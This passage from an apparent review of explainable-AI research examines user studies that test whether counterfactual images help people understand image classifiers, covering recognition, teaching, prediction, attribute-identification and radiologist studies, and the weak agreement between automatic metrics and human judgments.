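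Participants may have to recognise a change, learn the difference between two classes, predict the classifier's answer or identify the attributes it uses. The choice of task matters a great deal, because someone can do well at the first two without finding out anything about the classifier.

### Recognising what changed

*Explaining in Style* tested whether people could recognise the attributes that StylEx found. Each participant saw four short animations. The two on the left showed the same attribute changing, and participants had to pick which of the two on the right showed it too, so guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, other trials used an ordinary StyleGAN2 and changed the style numbers that differed most between the two classes. The table also gives the share of images whose classification flipped when up to ten of the attributes changed.

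| Classifier | StylEx: recognised | StylEx: flipped | Ordinary StyleGAN2: recognised | Ordinary StyleGAN2: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | 96.0% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 14.3% |
| Age of a face | 98.3% | 93.9% | 85.0% | 16.9% |
| Sick and healthy leaves | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 14.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 93.3% | 25.0% | 65.0% | 1.0% |

In the leaf images, people recognised both sets of attributes equally well, but the attributes from the ordinary StyleGAN2 rarely changed the classifier's decision, so a change can be easy for people to see and still have little effect on the classifier.

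In a second test, different participants described each change in one to four words. All of them used "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier. All the descriptions had a word in common for every StylEx attribute except one, but for fewer than half of the attributes from the ordinary StyleGAN2. This test is harder to pass by luck because participants had no list of answers to choose from.

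Kazimi and colleagues ran similar studies of DiffEx, which takes its attributes from a list written by GPT-4. Fifty people rated edited pictures from 1 to 5 on how well the edits showed the intended attribute and how well they left everything else unchanged. The edits averaged 3.4 for birds and 3.7 for faces on the first measure, and 3.2 for both on the second. Kazimi and colleagues conclude that their edits kept unrelated changes to a minimum, but 3.2 is weak support for that because it is barely above the middle of the scale.

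In the second study, 35 people saw edited birds and chose which of four attributes had changed. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM. However, DiffEx participants also saw the attribute's name next to the picture, so they could read the answer, while StylEx participants saw only the edited picture. The 12-point gap between DiffEx and StylEx may therefore reflect the value of a caption more than the quality of the images. Captions are a real advantage of DiffEx, but a person could also name StylEx's attributes and add captions to them.

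Experts in other studies try to spot the generated picture. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* (2025), seven ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three retinal images at a time for up to 20 seconds. Two were real and one was a contrast image, and all three showed the same condition. The participants could not tell generated photographs of the retina from real ones, but they picked out generated cross-sectional scans more often than the one in three expected by chance. Three of the eleven participants were authors of the paper. Like FID, this test measures only how realistic the images are.

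Knowing that some images are artificial may affect how people judge them. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning in medical education* describes a study that allows for this. Participants diagnose 18 chest X-rays, then learn that the next 18 will include both genuine and generated images, and the researchers can compare the two sets of answers.

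### Learning to tell the classes apart

Another test is whether contrast images make good teaching material. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, tried this with bird species, using patches of real photographs instead of a generator. Their method starts with one photograph that the classifier assigns to class a and another that it assigns to class b. It divides the classifier's features for each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, then replaces a cell of the first grid with a cell of the second, choosing the pair that raises the score for b most. It repeats this until the classifier's answer changes, which took an average of 5.3 replacements for similar species and 7.4 for randomly chosen ones.

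The highlighted region depended on the contrast species. The method highlighted the same region of the original bird 78% of the time when given a different photograph of the same contrast species, but only 42% of the time when given a different contrast species.

In the teaching study, 26 graduate students in machine learning took short lessons on two bird species at a time, with nine training photographs and five test photographs. When a student chose the wrong species during training, one version of the lesson highlighted the regions that distinguished the two birds, a second showed a Grad-CAM map, and a third showed only that the answer was wrong.

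Average test accuracy was 78.8% with the contrastive feedback, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 71.1% with no explanation. The advantage over no explanation is about 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. It was significant only at the 87% confidence level, and the advantage over Grad-CAM only at 51%, whereas researchers usually require 95%. In a follow-up with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 72.4% with the contrastive feedback and 61.7% without it. These results are encouraging, but Goyal and colleagues call for further study.

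Chiquier and colleagues found much larger effects with DIFFusion, which makes its images from the average difference between two classes. They compared three groups of ten students on butterflies, and three groups of ten on simulated black holes. The students had three minutes to study and then classified 50 new images, half from each class. The first group studied only labelled pictures. The other two spent one minute on the labelled pictures and two on videos of an image changing from one class to the other. One group's videos came from DIFFusion and the other's from the text-guided method that had learned a new word for each class.

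| Study material | Black holes: accuracy | Standard deviation | Butterflies: accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures only | 78.6% | 13.7 | 61.6% | 22.8 |
| Videos from the text-guided method | 77.2% | 11.5 | 62.8% | 16.8 |
| Videos from DIFFusion | 90.8% | 4.8 | 87.8% | 10.4 |

DIFFusion's advantage over labelled pictures was significant for both subjects, with p-values of 0.016 and 0.004. It also reduced the spread in students' scores, and nine of the ten who learned butterflies from it scored above 80%. The groups were small and made up of student volunteers rewarded with baked goods, but a gain of 26 percentage points in three minutes is large enough to take seriously.

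The students learned no more from the text-guided videos than from labelled pictures, even though they saw only images that had changed class. This control rules out the explanation that any video of a changing butterfly helps. The automatic measures were also a poor guide to teaching value. The text-guided method had flipped 100% of the butterflies, the same as DIFFusion, and its edited black holes were closer to the originals.

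#### Why good teaching isn't proof of a good explanation

These lessons test whether the images show the difference between the classes. DIFFusion produced images that did this without using a target classifier, so we can't infer from the students' success what a classifier uses.

Showing faithfully how a classifier decides can conflict with teaching people to tell the classes apart if the classifier relies on a shortcut. For example, if it recognises viceroy butterflies by their willow leaves, students who learn from faithful contrast images will look at the leaves and do badly on a test with varied foliage.

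Goyal and colleagues' explanations come from a classifier that was right about 79% of the time. In their study, an explanation could therefore score better for being faithful to the classifier, but only where the classifier and the birdwatchers rely on the same features.

### Predicting the classifier's answers

A more direct test asks participants to guess what the classifier will predict, including when it's wrong. Mertes and colleagues tested the GAN from *GANterfactual* with medical non-experts and the pneumonia classifier. Participants who saw contrast images understood the classifier significantly better than those who saw heat maps from LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. They were also more satisfied and trusted the classifier more. The improved understanding is the more useful result, because greater trust is only a benefit if the classifier is trustworthy.

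The group's next study involved a different kind of image. A contrast image shows that certain changes would alter the decision, but not which features the classifier ignores. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, generated images to fill this gap, which they call alterfactual explanations. An alterfactual image differs from the original as much as possible while the classifier's decision and the distance to its decision boundary stay the same:

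$$\max_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=f(x),\quad D(x')=D(x)$$

Here d measures the difference between two images, and D is the distance to the decision boundary. An alterfactual image of a monarch might have different leaves and light. If the classifier's scores stay the same, the leaves probably don't affect them.

To estimate the distance D, Mertes and colleagues train a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, to imitate the target classifier from the activations just before its last layer. A GAN then learns to keep this distance constant. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that only irrelevant features change. In a shoe classifier, a higher heel and a shorter shaft could push the score in opposite directions and cancel out.

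The classifier separated ankle boots from sneakers in small greyscale pictures with 96.7% accuracy. Its prediction stayed the same for 96.2% of the alterfactual images, which usually changed the colour of the shoe or the width of the shaft. Its prediction changed for 87.7% of the ordinary contrast images, which added or removed a shaft, for example.

The user study had 131 participants aged 18 to 29, in four groups. One group saw only the original pictures, the second also saw contrast images, the third also saw alterfactual images, and the fourth also saw both kinds. Each participant predicted the classifier's answer for eight shoes. The classifier had mislabelled four of them, so someone who named every shoe correctly would get half the answers right.

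| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Alterfactual images, against no explanation | 0.79 | 0.002 |
| Both kinds, against no explanation | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Alterfactual images, against contrast images | 0.51 | 0.042 |
| Both kinds, against contrast images | 0.69 | 0.006 |

Contrast images alone had an advantage of about 0.28 standard deviations over no explanation (calculated by subtraction), which was not significant. The p-values appear to be uncorrected for multiple comparisons. After a strict correction for the six possible pairs of groups, the advantage of showing both kinds would remain significant, but the result with p = 0.042 would not.

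Alterfactual images may also have succeeded because participants saw the explanation for the same shoe whose label they had to predict. An alterfactual image almost always has the same label as the original, so if it looks clearly like a boot, "boot" is a good guess. A contrast image has the opposite label, so using it to guess takes an extra step of reasoning. To rule this out, researchers would have to let participants study some shoes with explanations and then have them predict the labels of other shoes without explanations.

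After the predictions, participants rated how relevant the heel, the shaft, the width of the shaft and the colour were to the classifier. The group without explanations did this well, and about as well as the other three groups, probably because people already know how boots differ from sneakers. The three groups with explanations were also equally satisfied, with averages between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5, so their satisfaction ratings didn't reflect the study's main finding, that some of these groups predicted the classifier much better than others.

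### Finding the attributes a classifier uses

Familiar objects make it hard to tell whether participants learned something from an explanation or already knew it. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, avoided this problem by inventing two animals. Peeky and Stretchy are made of eight blocks and differ in the position of one pair of legs, which point inwards for Peeky and outwards for Stretchy. The program that draws them, Two4Two, can also vary their colour, posture, block shape and background independently.

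Sixt and colleagues made some animals ambiguous and gave the classifier other cues to use. Among the ambiguous animals, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Stretchies with clearly visible legs tended to have rounder blocks. Background and posture were unrelated to the class. Because Two4Two can redraw an animal with only one attribute changed, they could measure how much each attribute affected the trained classifier.

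The contrast images came from an invertible network, which can reconstruct an image exactly from its features. As with Mirror-CFE, the classifier's score is a linear function of the features, so the researchers moved the features in the direction of the classifier's weights and ran the network backwards to produce the new image. The much simpler comparison method showed people 50 ordinary pictures in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score. A third group saw automatically discovered concepts, highlighted in example pictures.

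Sixt and colleagues registered their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance. They recruited 240 people and analysed data from 192, after excluding those whose written answers showed they had misunderstood the task. Each participant judged whether five attributes were relevant to the classifier.

| Attribute | Relevant? | Predictions flipped by changing it alone | Correct with sorted pictures | Correct with contrast images |
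|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 41.7% | 85.9% | 100% |
| Colour | Yes | 7.1% | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | Yes | 3.9% | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background | No | 2.6% | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | No | about 3.5% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| All five | | | 80.8% | 84.5% |

Overall, the contrast images were not significantly better than the sorted pictures (p = 0.44). They helped people find the colour cue but made them worse at ruling out the background. The colour cue was hard to see in the sorted pictures because many Peekies were red and many Stretchies blue. An earlier study, *Two4Two* (2021), had found the same difficulty, with 43% of 30 participants noticing a colour cue when they had only sorted pictures. The tests for individual attributes were not part of the registered plan, though the researchers corrected them for multiple comparisons.

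The written answers explain the errors about the background, which changed slightly in the contrast images, about a tenth as much as the animal's colour did. Twenty-one people noticed the change, and 12 of them concluded that the classifier used the background. Viewers had no way to tell whether a small change had influenced the classifier or was only a side effect. The errors can't be due to a poor generator, because the invertible network loses no information.

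Some of the right answers are also debatable. Changing the block shape flipped only slightly more predictions than bending the animal. The researchers counted shape as relevant because it consistently pushed the score in one direction, while bending could push it either way. A participant could reasonably have thought that both mattered a little.

The group that saw highlighted concepts did far worse, with 32.2% correct, below the 50% expected from guessing. Colour, shape and posture all occupy the same part of the picture, so highlighting the animal couldn't show which of them mattered.

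Sixt and colleagues argue that asking people to identify the relevant attributes is a fairer test than the common alternatives. Recognising that a face has started to smile is too easy and doesn't show what people learned about the classifier. Asking whether the classifier is fit for use also works poorly, because participants in their pilot studies approved it even when they knew it was biased.

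Their result is a reason for caution about any method that hasn't been compared with plain examples. Sorting images by the classifier's score requires no generator or training, and here it did nearly as well as the contrast images. It may do worse on real photographs, which vary in many more ways than Peeky and Stretchy, but contrast images may do worse too, since no generator can invert a real photograph's attributes as cleanly. Sixt and colleagues estimate that testing a new method against their sorted images would cost only about £1,400.

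### What doctors made of the images

Doctors can judge details that other participants would miss. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 predictions, half of them false alarms, on a five-point scale. They saw each prediction twice, once with heat maps and once with an animation of the X-ray changing until the classifier no longer reported the disease.

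A useful explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in false ones. The animations raised the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on average (p = 0.01). They also raised it in false ones by 0.04 points, though that increase could easily be chance. The gap in confidence between correct and false predictions therefore grew by about a tenth of a point, which is a very small effect.

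One radiologist's comments are more informative than the averages because they include observations that a confidence rating can't record. According to *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), which introduced the animations, the radiologist found them more intuitive than heat maps for most conditions, but not for a collapsed lung. In two cases the classifier correctly reported a mass but apparently missed some large masses in the image. It also often seemed to respond to the edges of an abnormality, or even to the healthy lung on the other side.

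Singla and colleagues argued that heat maps are inconclusive when two conditions affect the same part of the lung. In a later version of their X-ray paper, they tested this with twelve radiology residents. The residents judged the classifier's decisions with no explanation, a heat map, CycleGAN's images, and images from progressive exaggeration. Only progressive exaggeration significantly improved their reported understanding compared with no explanation. But these were the residents' own ratings, and people can feel that they understand a classifier without being able to predict its decisions.

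Radiologists have also judged whether the changes in contrast images make medical sense. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), for example, had them do this for chest X-rays, using a method based on StylEx. Radiologists' approval is reassuring about the classifier, but it is a poor measure of whether the explanation is correct. If a classifier relies on the grain of one hospital's scanner, the correct contrast image will show a change that looks medically irrelevant.

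*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless look-alikes. For each classifier, a generative model produced versions of the same skin lesion that the classifier rated as more and less malignant, and dermatologists described the differences. These included features that dermatologists use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, but also undesirable ones, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

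Generated images don't come with descriptions, so the doctors in this study described what had changed and said whether it was medically meaningful. They can do this reliably without knowing anything about the classifier, and they didn't have to judge whether an explanation was good. Their descriptions will still reflect any mistakes the generator makes, so someone would have to vary the skin texture alone to confirm that the classifier responds to it.

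### Contrast images made by people

Most methods assume that the best contrast image is the one closest to the original. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2023) checked this assumption in *Counterfactual explanations for misclassified images* by asking people to make their own contrast images. In two studies, participants edited misclassified images to show what would have led the classifier to the right answer. The researchers then compared these edited images with contrast images that several algorithms had made for the same mistakes.

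People made large, meaningful changes that brought the image closer to a typical member of the contrast class, rather than the smallest possible edits. For example, if a classifier had labeled a badly written 9 as a 4, a person might redraw the whole loop, while an algorithm would darken a few pixels in the gap.

This is evidence against using closeness as the main measure of quality, and it supports methods that continue past the decision boundary until the change is easy to see. But the participants were showing what a good 9 looks like, and they couldn't have known how small a change would flip the classifier's decision. A graded series, like those from progressive exaggeration, can include both the first image that flips the decision and a clearer one further on.

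### Whether automatic measures agree with people

Researchers could skip most user studies if automatic measures predicted what people think of an explanation. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, using 167 participants and 85 explanations. The explanations were rows of a table, not images. One might change a mushroom's odour so that the classifier called it edible instead of poisonous. The other two datasets concerned obesity and heart disease.

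Participants rated each explanation for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The researchers averaged the five ratings and compared the averages with seven automatic measures, including the number of changed features, the distance from the original and agreement with a second classifier. Over all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the ratings (0.31). It compares how close an example is to its new class and to the nearest other class. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in absolute value.

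The pattern also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, ratings correlated negatively with the number and size of the changes, with coefficients between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, they correlated positively with several measures, including how much of the important information the explanation changed. For heart disease, there was no significant correlation. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. However, their rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing it. If they used the ratings as recorded, these preferences would be the other way round, though the correlations would be just as weak.

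Combining the measures didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model. On average, four of the five predicted the ratings worse than guessing the mean, and the fifth often failed to converge. In the example the researchers describe in most detail, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination accounted for a third of the variation. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, so it may have missed moderate ones.

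There is little comparable evidence for contrast images. Liedeker and colleagues cite a study of reconstructed photographs in which standard similarity measures matched people's judgments of recognisability poorly, but those images weren't explanations. The closest evidence comes from the teaching and Two4Two studies. In the teaching study, Chiquier and colleagues' text-guided butterfly images all changed class but taught students nothing extra. In the Two4Two images, the change in the background would barely affect a distance measure, but it misled a fifth of the participants.

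A proper test would need many contrast images from several methods. For each image, it would need the automatic scores and the answers of people asked to work out what the classifier used. Satisfaction ratings alone wouldn't be enough, since participants in the shoe study were equally satisfied with explanations that helped them and those that didn't.
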